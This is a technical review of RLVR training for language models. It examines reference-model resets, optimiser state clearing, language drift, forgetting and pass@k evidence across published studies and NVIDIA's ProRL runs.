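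Suppose a group of eight responses contains two correct ones, X and Y. Y is 20 times as likely under the policy as under the reference, and the probabilities of the other seven are unchanged. At β = 0.01, the rules weight the correct responses as follows.

| Method | X | Y | Both, just after a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, advantage only | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| AGRO | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| GGPO | 2.50 | −0.23 | 1.13 |

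GGPO can lower the probability of a correct response. In a group of eight with two correct responses, this happens to one of them once the policy has raised its probability more than seven times as much as the other's. Over 1,000 tokens, an average difference of 0.2% per token is enough. In moderation, the rule is useful because it favours correct solutions that training has reinforced less, but with an old reference it can undo progress.

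Zhang and Zhang measured how evenly GGPO spread its weight among correct responses near the end of the β = 0.1 runs. The score was 0.58 with a fixed reference and 0.69 with resets, where 1 is perfectly even. They caution that this doesn't establish how much of the accuracy gain comes from the weighting.

In a more informative test, they removed Δ from GGPO's weights, which left the method with no reference model. It scored 45.12, about 12 points better than GGPO with a fixed reference and only 1.5 points worse than GGPO with resets on the same seed. So resets helped GGPO mostly by removing harm that the fixed reference had caused. Having a recent reference also helped, but by far less than the headline gain of 13.6 points suggests.

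AGRO's smaller gain fits the same explanation. Because β multiplies Δ, a correct response that drifts 20 nats further than another loses only 0.2 of its reward.

In GRPO, a reset changes only the separate penalty, and this apparently had little effect on accuracy at β = 0.01. That coefficient is 100 times NVIDIA's, so the result counts against the idea that GRPO generally needs resets to keep learning. But the experiment was run under different conditions from NVIDIA's. It started from a pretrained model, trained only on mathematics, cut responses off at 2,048 tokens, and didn't use resets in response to a stalled run. Zhang and Zhang also discarded questions whose responses were all correct or all incorrect. According to Skywork, the penalty acts on those questions without any reward signal to oppose it.

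The drift figures cover only AGRO and GGPO, so they don't show how far GRPO's policy had moved from its reference. The experiment also has no GRPO run without a penalty. It therefore tests whether moving the reference helps GRPO, but not whether GRPO needs a reference at all.

Preference training had already used moving references, and there the reference is also part of the learning signal. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses, and its loss compares how far each response's probability under the policy has moved from its probability under the reference. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) applied moving references to DPO and two related methods. One version blends a little of the policy into the reference at every step, and another replaces the reference with the current policy at fixed intervals. The resulting models reportedly kept performing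 well even after moving far from the initial reference.

Elastic Reset, a method from 2023, resets the policy instead of the reference model. It periodically replaces the policy with a running average of its weights, then sets that average back to the starting model. This is meant to increase reward with less drift, whereas resetting the reference model permits more drift.

### Drift and entropy in the same runs

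Zhang and Zhang also logged the average Δ and the entropy over the last 800 updates, for the runs at β = 0.01.

| Method | Reference | Average Δ from current reference (nats) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGRO | Fixed | 19.2 | 0.19 |
| AGRO | Reset every 160 | 3.8 | 0.07 |
| AGRO | Reset every 320 | 6.6 | 0.10 |
| GGPO | Fixed | 6.0 | 0.35 |
| GGPO | Reset every 160 | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| GGPO | Reset every 320 | 0.7 | 0.18 |

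Only the fixed-reference rows measure drift from the starting model. Those figures are rough because they cover only training questions to which the model gave both right and wrong responses.

Even so, more drift does not always mean lower accuracy. AGRO moved more than three times as far from the starting model as GGPO did, and scored 8.5 points higher. GGPO's weighting limited its policy's drift but considerably lowered its accuracy.

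Resets lowered entropy for both methods while raising accuracy. NVIDIA treats falling entropy as a warning sign in its comparison, but a developer who applied that standard here would have picked the less accurate run with both methods. Part of the decline may be harmless, because a pretrained model spreads probability over many poor continuations and a fixed reference keeps pulling the policy back towards them.

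Lower entropy could still make a model less likely to find an answer when given many attempts. Zhang and Zhang checked this at each method's default setting, a fixed reference for GRPO and resets every 160 updates for the others. The figures come from one seed.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.24 | 47.43 | 62.68 |
| GRPO | 42.55 | 61.38 | 69.39 |
| AGRO | 45.06 | 61.96 | 69.19 |
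| GGPO | 46.60 | 66.22 | 73.90 |

All three trained models still outperform the starting model at 32 attempts, GGPO by 11.2 points. Their leads shrink with more attempts, so the curves might cross beyond 32. There are no pass@32 figures for the same method with and without resets, so GGPO's advantage could come from its weighting rule rather than its resets. AGRO also used resets, and its pass@32 is no better than that of GRPO with a fixed reference.

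### What clearing the optimiser does

NVIDIA's hard resets replaced the reference and cleared the state of AdamW, the optimiser that turns gradients into changes to the weights. For every weight, AdamW keeps a running average m of recent gradients g and another, v, of their squares. With the usual settings, each update changes them as follows:

$$m\leftarrow 0.9\,m+0.1\,g,\qquad v\leftarrow 0.999\,v+0.001\,g^2$$

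Both averages start at zero and are too low at first, so AdamW corrects them using the number of updates t since the start:

$$\hat m=\frac{m}{1-0.9^t},\qquad \hat v=\frac{v}{1-0.999^t}$$

It then moves the weight by the learning rate times m̂/√v̂, in the direction that reduces the loss. (A tiny constant prevents division by zero, and AdamW also shrinks the weights slightly.)

Clearing the optimizer state sets m (the running average of the gradient g), v (the running average of g²) and t (the step count) to zero. At the next update, m is 0.1g and v is 0.001g². Bias correction rescales these to g and g², so the ratio m/√v becomes g/|g|, which is 1 or −1. Every weight with a non-negligible gradient therefore moves by about the full learning rate, which is 0.000002 at NVIDIA, regardless of the gradient's size.

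When a weight's gradients are mostly noise, they largely cancel in m, so a typical update is only about 0.23 times the learning rate. The first update after clearing is more than four times that size and depends entirely on one batch. Update sizes return to nearly normal within about 20 updates, or five of NVIDIA's steps.

The longer-lasting effect comes from v, which reflects roughly the last thousand updates. If a weight receives a single gradient 100 times its usual size, v becomes about 11 times as large, and later updates to that weight are 3.3 times smaller. The excess in v takes about 700 updates, or 175 NVIDIA steps, to halve, while clearing v removes it immediately.

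This could help explain why NVIDIA saw policy updates shrink as its runs went on. The k3 penalty can occasionally produce a huge gradient, and a few of these would inflate v and slow learning long afterwards. A reference reset prevents such gradients for a while, since the penalty's gradient is zero when the policy and the reference are identical, but it leaves v inflated. In that case, it would be clearing the optimiser state that speeds learning up again. However, trainers commonly cap the overall gradient before it reaches the optimiser, which makes such spikes smaller, and NVIDIA published no measurements of v. A reference reset can also help without clearing the state, since AGRO and GGPO both improved that way.

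### Tests on game-playing agents

The experiments that isolate the effect of clearing the optimiser come from earlier reinforcement learning on video games. Agents such as DQN and its successor Rainbow learn to predict how many points each action will eventually earn. Their training targets come partly from a frozen copy of the network, the *target network*, which the training program replaces at intervals. Replacing it changes the objective abruptly, as a reference reset does, but the change is much bigger than in a reference reset because a KL penalty is usually only a small part of the loss.

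Asadi, Fakoor and Sabach (2023), in *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL*, cleared the running averages in Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based, each time Rainbow replaced its target network. Scores improved on most of 12 Atari games, with 10 seeds each, and on average across a larger set of 55. The cosine similarity between m, the running average of past gradients, and the current gradient was 0.39 just before a replacement and close to zero just after, so the old average no longer carried useful information about direction.

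They then cleared m and v separately. Clearing only m didn't help, but clearing only v helped a lot, which is consistent with stale step sizes being the main problem. Clearing the whole optimizer state at random times also helped somewhat, though less than clearing it at each replacement. A hard reset could therefore help partly because it clears this state, even if the old reference was doing no harm.

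Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024) got the opposite result in *Adam on Local Time*. They trained DQN on 10 Atari games and measured its score as a percentage of human performance.

| Optimiser treatment when the target changes | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Clear m, v and t | 23.5% |
| Set t to zero, keep m and v | 65.7% |

Setting only t to zero makes AdamW correct averages that don't need correcting. If the gradients haven't changed, the next update is about a third of its normal size. Updates shrink to about 15% of normal by the twelfth, then slowly recover. The smaller updates protect the network when a new objective produces larger gradients. According to a formula from Ellis and colleagues, after a very large jump in gradient size, ordinary Adam's first update is about 3.2 times the intended size, rising to about 6.6 times by the twelfth. Real jumps were far smaller. In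 one of their PPO runs, the gradient norm rose by about 29% after each new batch.

They also repeated the test on the games that Asadi and colleagues had used. Full clearing roughly matched the published scores but still scored lower than their own version of plain Adam. The two teams' results may therefore differ because of how well each tuned its baseline.

Fully clearing the optimizer state did serious damage in PPO, which is more similar to GRPO than DQN is. But Ellis and colleagues cleared the state at every new batch, which left too few updates to rebuild the averages. NVIDIA reports only three hard resets in a run of at least 8,000 updates, so any harm from each reset would have had plenty of time to fade. Language models also start from extensive pretraining and use very low learning rates. Ellis and colleagues leave reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training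 language models, to future work.

### A two-by-two test on a stalled run

Finding out which half of a hard reset helped NVIDIA would require continuing a stalled run in four ways. NVIDIA's first run and its continuation cover two of them.

| | Optimiser state kept | Optimiser state cleared |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference kept** | Programming score fell sharply | Missing |
| **Reference reset** | Missing | Scores kept improving |

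Zhang and Zhang's GRPO runs don't fill the lower-left cell, because their resets were scheduled from the start, not made to rescue a stalled run.

All four continuations should start from the same checkpoint, including its saved optimiser state, and use the same data and settings. The criterion for calling a run stalled should be fixed in advance, and the final scores should come from problems that were not used to judge whether a run had stalled.

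Each continuation would need to run for at least 250 NVIDIA steps, or 1,000 updates, for the old v to fade. Running each of the four continuations with three seeds would take 3,000 steps in total, somewhat more than NVIDIA's original run. If results varied as little between seeds as they did in Zhang and Zhang, the standard error for the average effect of either change would be about 0.1 points. Results from a stalled or unstable run would probably vary more.

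If the old reference caused the stall, both continuations with a new reference should recover, whether or not the optimiser state is cleared. If inflated values of v caused it, both continuations with a cleared optimiser should recover, although the one with the old reference might stall again as new spikes occur. If only the continuation with both changes recovers, that would support making them together, as NVIDIA's hard reset does.

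A fifth continuation, with β set to zero and the optimiser state kept, would test whether the run needs a reference model at all. If it does as well as the continuation with a new reference, removing the penalty would be the simpler fix. If none of the five recovers, the cause is probably something else, such as too few responses per question, which is how Liu and colleagues explain the plateau at 3,000 steps.

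## Experiments on drift in language, prompts and previously solved problems

The KL in a training log can stay low while the model's reasoning becomes harder to read, its predictions for other text shift, or it stops being able to solve problems it once could. Researchers have measured each of these changes separately, but none compared runs with and without a reference reset. We therefore have to infer the likely effect of a reset from what each measure compares.

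### A definition of language drift

Models trained with RLVR sometimes write reasoning that people struggle to follow. R1-Zero, for example, mixed English and Chinese. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, asked whether rewarding correct answers is enough to allow this. They define a model's language drift as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\mathrm{human}}(\cdot\,|\,x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\,|\,x))\big]$$

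where P_human is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write for question x. Nobody can compute it, so the proofs treat it as fixed but unknown. Unlike the usual penalty, this measure starts from human language instead of the starting model, and it puts the human distribution first. It becomes infinite if the policy never writes something that people sometimes would.

Sullivan and Koller model an RLVR run as any sequence of policies whose expected reward never falls. In their first theorem, they prove that drift in such a sequence has no upper limit. They do this by blending the starting model with a policy that always writes the same piece of reasoning, the one people would be least likely to write, and then gives the best answer. As the blend approaches that policy, the reward doesn't fall, but the probability of all other reasoning goes to zero and the drift goes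 to infinity.

Drift does have a limit in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked answers. The worked answers include reasoning, so a model that stopped producing such reasoning would fit the data worse. The second theorem uses this to put a finite ceiling on drift, but the ceiling can be very high because it depends on how many times more likely any possible response is in human writing than in the training data. Sullivan and Koller accept that a fine-tuning run can drift further than an RLVR run on the same task.

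The third theorem is that loosening any limit a developer sets on drift allows a higher reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that keeping a model's reasoning readable must reduce performance on the hardest tasks.

### What the theorems leave open

The first theorem describes what the reward permits, but nothing in particular pushes real training towards the least human reasoning. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training with a 0/1 reward ends at the perfect-reward policy closest to the starting model. This is compatible with the first theorem, which covers every path that the reward allows, including the one that idealised training takes.

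The third theorem is weaker than it seems. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and a policy makes fewer errors than they do but keeps the relative frequencies of their solutions the same among the correct ones and among the incorrect ones.

| Policy's error rate | Language drift, human distribution first (nats) | Divergence with the policy first (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
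| 1% | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| One in a million | 1.06 | 0.11 |
| 0 | Infinite | 0.11 |

The policy in the last row writes only solutions that people write, but its language drift is infinite because it never makes the mistakes people make. For policies that still make some mistakes, each tenfold cut in errors adds only about 0.23 nats of drift. The theorem therefore doesn't show that higher reward makes reasoning less readable.

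Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a change in the answers alone can satisfy the theorem, but they count such a change as language drift. They argue that on a problem people nearly always get wrong, a model that kept human reasoning would have to give right answers after wrong reasoning. However, the proofs assume that people have some chance of writing every possible response, so the model could instead learn to produce the rare correct human solution.

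The table also shows why the theorem doesn't contradict the earlier calculation, in which perfect reward needs only finite divergence. That calculation uses the divergence from the starting model, with the policy first, and assumes that the starting model has some chance of being right. This divergence can stay finite when the policy stops giving wrong answers. The theorem uses the divergence with human language first and assumes that people have some chance of giving every wrong answer, so it becomes infinite when the policy stops giving them.

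In the ideal case, a KL penalty would restore a limit on language drift. With a 0/1 reward and a fixed reference, the best policy lowers the probability of any response by at most a factor of exp(1/β), so it can have at most 1/β nats more language drift than the reference. In principle, each reset raises that limit by another 1/β nats. But at NVIDIA's β of 0.0001, the limit is already 10,000 nats per response, which is too high to protect readability.

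### Novel and familiar tasks

Sullivan and Koller expected language drift mainly when a model has to discover new behaviour. To test this, they trained three small pretrained models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They trained each model five times with DAPO and five times with supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's worked solutions. Responses were limited to 256 tokens.

Before training, the models didn't stop after answering a question but generated more questions and answered those too. The reward was based on the last answer, which often belonged to the wrong question. Qwen already got many of the original questions right and mainly had to learn to stop, while Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve the problems.

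Since nobody can compute language drift directly, Sullivan and Koller measured how easily other models could follow the reasoning. They cut off each response at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and had three small instruction-tuned models guess the final answer without seeing the question. A guess counted if it matched the trained model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. In a second test, the guesses came from other runs of the same model with the same training method.

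The legibility figures in the table are the area under the RLVR curve minus the area under the fine-tuning curve, so a negative number means the RLVR reasoning was harder to follow.

| | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training, counting first and last answers | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
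| Legibility to outside models | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| The same, at matched accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Legibility to other runs | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| The same, at matched accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

The results fit the hypothesis. RLVR reasoning was harder to follow only for the two models to which the task was new. Copies of these models trained in separate runs also had trouble following one another's reasoning, which suggests that each run produced its own reasoning habits.

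But novelty varied only between models, so some other feature of Qwen could explain the difference. Training one model on both a familiar and a novel task would be a better test. The comparison also uses fine-tuning as the baseline instead of the starting model. Fine-tuning teaches a model to copy human solutions, so it may have made the reasoning clearer while RLVR left it much as it was.

The drift was also mild. When a Llama model trained with RLVR was asked what a $100 dog grooming costs after a 30% discount, it wrote that "the cost of the dog is $100" and then correctly answered $70. The wording confuses the dog with the grooming, but it is still readable. Sullivan and Koller did not test the third theorem experimentally but plan to do so in a later version.

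### Drift on the prompts

A language model assigns probabilities to the tokens of a question as well as to those of its response. RLVR trains only on the response tokens, and the usual KL penalty covers only those, but the same parameters predict both. Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma*, measured divergence on questions and responses separately while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and a fixed KL coefficient of 0.01. Over 240 steps, the divergence rose steadily on questions but stayed nearly flat on responses.

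They then tried two remedies: replacing the response penalty with a penalty on question drift, and giving more weight to questions that the starting model found likely. Their full method, Environment-Regularized Policy Optimization (ERPO), uses both.

| Training | KL on questions | KL on responses | MATH-500 accuracy, temperatures up to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.97 | 0.06 | 68.8% |
| GRPO with question weighting | 0.59 | 0.01 | 76.1% |
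| GRPO with the question penalty instead | 0.004 | 0.10 | 80.9% |
| ERPO | 0.08 | 0.07 | 78.7% |

The first two columns aren't strictly comparable. A true divergence over questions would average over questions the model generates, but Zhou and colleagues average over the training questions. Their figure is better read as a sign that the model's predictions have changed.

It is less clear that this movement causes the harm. Question weighting alone produced more than half of the best improvement while leaving most of the question drift in place. The main comparison is also made at step 240, which favors the new methods. In one evaluation setting, GRPO's accuracy fell from 73.6% at step 200 to 58.4% at step 240, and ERPO's lead grew from 5 points to 20. With 16 responses per question instead of 8, ERPO's lead on MATH-500 was only 2.6 points.

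In a longer run of 1,000 steps, GRPO's accuracy began to fall at high temperatures after about 400 steps, and later at all temperatures. ERPO's accuracy fell less, but it didn't completely avoid collapse. Zhou and colleagues also report that GRPO failed to converge without a KL penalty, although DAPO trained without one in the same study.

Resetting the reference in ordinary GRPO would not directly limit question drift, because the penalty isn't computed on the question's tokens. If a penalty did apply to those tokens, a reset would allow more drift. Zhou and colleagues calculated the starting model's scores once and used them throughout.

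A KL curve also covers only the training questions, where the policy may change most. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and DAPO for 200 steps and found that its responses to a given question became more alike. They counted the three-word fragments of symbolic reasoning that recurred in at least half of the responses to a question. Between steps 50 and 200, the count rose from 856 to 4,673 on training questions and from 840 to 3,476 on unseen ones. So responses also narrow on questions outside the training set, but less than measurements on training questions would suggest.

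### Problems learned and forgotten

An average score can also hide changes in which problems a model solves. *RLoop* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of checkpoints from a DAPO run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For each pair, it measured the share of validation problems that only the later checkpoint solved (learning) and the share that only the earlier one solved (forgetting). The model kept learning new problems throughout, but forgetting rates often exceeded 10% and reached 35%. Early in training, the model learned more than it forgot. Later the two roughly balanced, and the average score stalled or fell.

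Some of this forgetting is probably sampling noise. Zeng and colleagues drew 32 responses per problem. If one correct response counts as solving a problem, a model with a constant 2% success rate would solve it in 48% of tests. If the same checkpoint were tested twice, it would solve the problem in the first test but not the second 25% of the time, which would look like forgetting. The validation set, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so a forgetting rate of 10% is three problems. But Zeng and colleagues found more forgetting between more distant checkpoints, which noise alone wouldn't cause. Testing each checkpoint twice would show how much of the forgetting is real.

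The proposed remedy, RLoop, periodically restarts the policy. Each round runs reinforcement learning for 200 steps and collects the correct responses to problems the model solved less than 10% of the time. RLoop then goes back to the model from the start of the round, fine-tunes it on those responses and begins the next round from the fine-tuned model. Three rounds took about as much computation as 600 steps of ordinary training.

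| | Base model (pretrained) | Ordinary RLVR | RLoop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, four benchmarks | 16.8% | 31.5% | 34.4% |
| Pass@32, four benchmarks | 47.6% | 48.3% | 55.7% |
| Pass@32, without AIME 2024 | 47.9% | 43.3% | 49.9% |

The last row leaves out AIME 2024 because Zeng and colleagues used it to choose checkpoints. On the other three benchmarks, ordinary training lowered pass@32 below the base model's level, while RLoop raised it slightly above that level.

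RLoop forgot about as much as ordinary training within a round, but less from one round to the next. The comparison doesn't show whether the restart caused the difference, because RLoop also fine-tunes on rare successes. Fine-tuning the latest policy on those successful responses, without restarting, would separate the two effects.

Zeng and colleagues also say the restarts prevent a collapse like the one that ended the ordinary run at around 750 steps, after its gradients exploded. But no RLoop round lasts more than 200 steps, and the ordinary run was stable for about 600. Such a collapse isn't inevitable either, since JustRL trained another model for 4,380 steps without a penalty.

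A reference reset does nearly the opposite of RLoop. It keeps the latest policy, including whatever that policy has forgotten, and removes the penalty for drifting from the older reference model. It is therefore likely to allow more forgetting, unless that penalty was itself destabilising the run.

### Whether KL predicts forgetting

Forgetting can also affect skills outside the training task. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty barely changed the benchmark scores, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them considerably for similar gains on the training task. The model's divergence from its starting point, measured on the training task, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

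They studied the relationship more closely in a small image classifier, which they trained to tell odd digits from even ones and then tested on pictures of clothing. The divergence explained 96% of the variation when computed with the starting model first, and 93% with the policy first, as in the usual penalty. The size of the weight changes explained only 34% to 58%, depending on how they measured it.

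Shenfeld and colleagues also used the small classifier for a causal test, fine-tuning it on labels calculated to give perfect accuracy with the least divergence from the starting model. It forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning, so the important difference was how far the model diverged rather than which algorithm trained it.

Later results are more mixed. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that higher KL was associated with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, although each correlation used only six models. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found no link between KL and forgetting under GRPO with a KL penalty. This is weak evidence against the rule, because the penalty kept KL from rising steadily and left little variation to explain. Still,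 KL may distinguish reinforcement learning from fine-tuning better than it predicts forgetting within a single RLVR run.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) suggests examining the model's internal circuits. In its experiments on science questions, reinforcement learning preserved more of the circuits behind earlier skills than fine-tuning did, but the model learned the new task more slowly.

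The penalty may matter little in short runs. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO with β at 0.05 and at zero over two passes through the data. Both versions had similar gains and losses, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. The paper attributes the low forgetting to training on the model's own responses. In *APO*, though, the harm from dropping the penalty appeared late in training, so two passes may be too few to reveal it.

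If the relationship between KL and forgetting holds over thousands of steps, resetting the reference model allows more forgetting because the policy can move further from the starting model.

### How much the weights change

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the stored weights of public models before and after training. Supervised fine-tuning changed 81% to 99% of the weights, and RLVR 8% to 64%. Five of the RLVR models started from the same distilled 1.5-billion-parameter checkpoint as NVIDIA's.

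| Model | Training tasks | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | Mathematics | 46.2% |
| Archer-Code | Code | 47.5% |
| DeepCoder | Code | 54.5% |
| NVIDIA, first version | Five areas | 61.6% |
| NVIDIA, ProRL v2 | Five areas | 63.7% |

NVIDIA's models changed the most, but they were also trained for a long time on unusually varied tasks, so we can't tell from the table how much the resets contributed. The last thousand or so steps added only 2 percentage points to the share of weights that had changed. This measure counts each changed weight once, however far it moves, so the model may still have been changing substantially.

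The number of weights that appear unchanged also depends on numerical precision. These models store weights in bfloat16, which has only about three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are 0.00012 apart, so a weight has to move by about half that before its stored value changes. At NVIDIA's learning rate of 0.000002, this takes around 30 full-sized updates in the same direction. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparently unchanged weights changed. Shenfeld and colleagues trained in the more precise float32 format and got the same performance with almost no unchanged weights.

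There is more robust evidence about the singular values of each weight matrix, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Zhu and colleagues found that RLVR left the largest singular values nearly unchanged, even in a long NVIDIA run, while fine-tuning shifted them noticeably. *ISO* (2026) reports the same stability in other runs without special constraints, and proposes an optimiser that keeps the singular values fixed and changes only the directions.

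Small changes to the weights can still have large effects on behaviour. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that training a random 1% of a model's parameters matches full RLVR. So even if a model's singular values stay stable, it may stop writing readable reasoning or solving problems it used to solve. A reference reset doesn't directly limit weight changes and could permit more of them, but none of these studies tested whether it does.

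## Benchmark tests of whether long training widens what a model can solve

Models trained with RLVR usually solve more problems than their base models when each gets one attempt per problem, but most solve slightly fewer when each gets thousands. This is also true of the models that NVIDIA trained for 2,000 and 3,000 steps with reference resets. The exceptions are mainly on logic puzzles, and on some of these NVIDIA's model still solves more than its base model after thousands of attempts.

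### Curves that cross

Yue and colleagues started this dispute in April 2025 by comparing whole pass@k curves. For mathematics, they compared pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to versions that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning alone. They drew up to 128 responses per problem on MATH-500, Minerva and GSM8K, and up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC.

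The trained models did better with one sample per problem (k = 1), but the base models caught up at tens or hundreds of samples and then overtook them. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. The pattern was the same in programming and visual mathematics, although most of the base models there were already fine-tuned. On AIME 2024, the trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 problems, all among the 23 its base model solved.

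The base model also assigned the trained model's responses about the same per-token likelihood as the likelier of its own responses. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes existing solutions more frequent and adds no new ones. The likelihood test is weak support for this conclusion because it covers only two problems and averages over all the tokens in a response. In a 1,000-token solution, a single decisive step to which the base model gives a probability of one in 100,000 raises perplexity, the measure they used, by only about 1%.

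A KL penalty did not preserve the range of problems the base model could solve. With a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 was about the same as without a penalty, but pass@128 was much lower. This is a single comparison, but it is evidence against the idea that staying close to the reference model keeps rare solutions available.

### Were the runs too short?

The usual reply is that these models had not trained long enough. NVIDIA describes conventional training as "Few-hundred steps, one domain" and says such runs gave reinforcement learning a reputation for only sharpening what a model already does.

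The runs for which Yue and colleagues give lengths were short. One of their programming models had trained for 832 steps, and their own GRPO run lasted 450 steps. With 128 questions per step and 8 responses to each, that run generated about 460,000 responses. At NVIDIA's settings, 2,000 steps would generate 8.2 million.

| Step | Pass@1, training questions | Pass@1, test questions | Pass@256, training questions | Pass@256, test questions |
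|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 67.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 65.3 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 64.3 | 63.9 |

More training lowered pass@256 in this run, which is some evidence against the reply. But the run used only 2,000 training questions and went through them about 29 times. After step 150, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training questions and by only 3 on the test questions, so the model was probably overfitting. A long run on varied questions could give a different result.

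NVIDIA's ProRL v2 announcement reports that pass@1 and pass@k both rise over thousands of training steps, "expanding the base model's reasoning boundary". It also reports strong pass rates on tasks where base models "always failed", even with "aggressive sampling". As a further sign of originality, it says that the trained model's outputs share fewer word sequences with pretraining data.

The announcement doesn't state k for any of these claims, or how many failures count as "always". After 16 failures in a row, a model could still have a success rate as high as 17%, by the usual 95% confidence limit. Less overlap with pretraining data shows only that the wording has changed.

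### Gains and losses in NVIDIA's models

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested both of NVIDIA's checkpoints against the distilled model they started from. Four of the paper's authors also signed the ProRL v2 announcement, so this is not a hostile review.

They sampled each mathematics question up to 8,192 times and each question in other subjects up to 2,048 times. A question counts as a gain if only the trained model solves it at least once, and a loss if only the base model does. The table also includes AceReason, another NVIDIA series, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus. For OLMo-2, the test covered only mathematics, with 256 samples per question.

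| Trained model | Parameters | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, first version | 1.5 billion | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| NVIDIA, ProRL v2 | 1.5 billion | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason | 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason | 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
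| OLMo-2 | 1 billion | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. If a model and its base were equally capable, random sampling would produce about as many gains as losses. Chance could easily account for Phi-4's 16 gains and 23 losses, and perhaps for OLMo-2's 83 and 104, but not for the losses of NVIDIA's 1.5-billion-parameter models.

Still, the ratio of losses to gains overstates the damage, because NVIDIA's starting model had solved three times as many questions as it had missed, so many more could be lost than gained. The first version solved 4.3% of the questions that the starting model had missed and failed on 6.4% of those that the starting model had solved. For ProRL v2, the figures are 5.7% and 6.8%.

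The two NVIDIA checkpoints each solved 2,436 questions, compared with 2,563 for the starting model. The extra thousand steps brought 12 more gains and 12 more losses, so pass@k did not keep rising on these benchmarks at these sample sizes. But the counts exclude the logic puzzles, where NVIDIA reported its largest improvement.

For the first version, 26 of the losses were on SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts more than reasoning. The losses on the three programming benchmarks matter more because luck has little effect there. The model gained 16 questions on those benchmarks and lost 37.

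Wu and colleagues also followed the same starting model through 300 steps of DAPO, which has no KL penalty. Its pass@256 on Olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. NVIDIA's first version fell from 92.7% to 89.3% on the same benchmark after a much longer run, but at k = 8,192. Losses are harder to see at a larger k because more attempts can still find solutions that have become rare. The figures therefore don't establish that NVIDIA's penalty, resets or wider range of tasks protected the model, but they also don't suggest that its longer run did more damage.

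The usual entropy measurements wouldn't have revealed these losses, because a model can vary its wording more while its answers become more uniform. In NVIDIA's model, average entropy per token rose from 0.44 to 0.52, as the recipe was designed to do, but the entropy of the final answers, calculated from 32 responses per question, fell from 1.30 to 0.66. Much of that fall is welcome, since the model gave fewer wrong answers.

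### Logic puzzles and answer formats

Wu and colleagues plotted separate curves for puzzles from Reasoning Gym, the collection that supplied NVIDIA's logic training data. They focused on tasks NVIDIA had singled out as hard for the starting model. Each cell below gives the starting model's pass@k, followed by that of NVIDIA's first version.

| Puzzle | k = 1 | k = 64 | Largest k |
|---|---|---|---|
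| Hard graph colouring | 12%, 96% | 82%, 100% | 100%, 100% (2,048) |
| Dice probabilities | 0%, 18% | 20%, 100% | 100%, 100% (8,192) |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0%, 88% | 19%, 100% | 90%, 100% (4,096) |
| BoxNet, a planning task | 2%, 10% | 15%, 28% | 35%, 49% (16,384) |
| Counting animals' legs | 4%, 28% | 28%, 30% | 40%, 30% (1,024) |
| Power functions | 47%, 62% | 100%, 90% | 100%, 90% (1,024) |

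On dice, the starting model solved none of the puzzles with up to four attempts each but all of them with 8,192, so a test that stopped at four could have wrongly suggested that the model was unable to solve them. On BoxNet, NVIDIA's model remained well ahead of the starting model even at 16,384 attempts, which is the best evidence here that long training widens what a model can solve.

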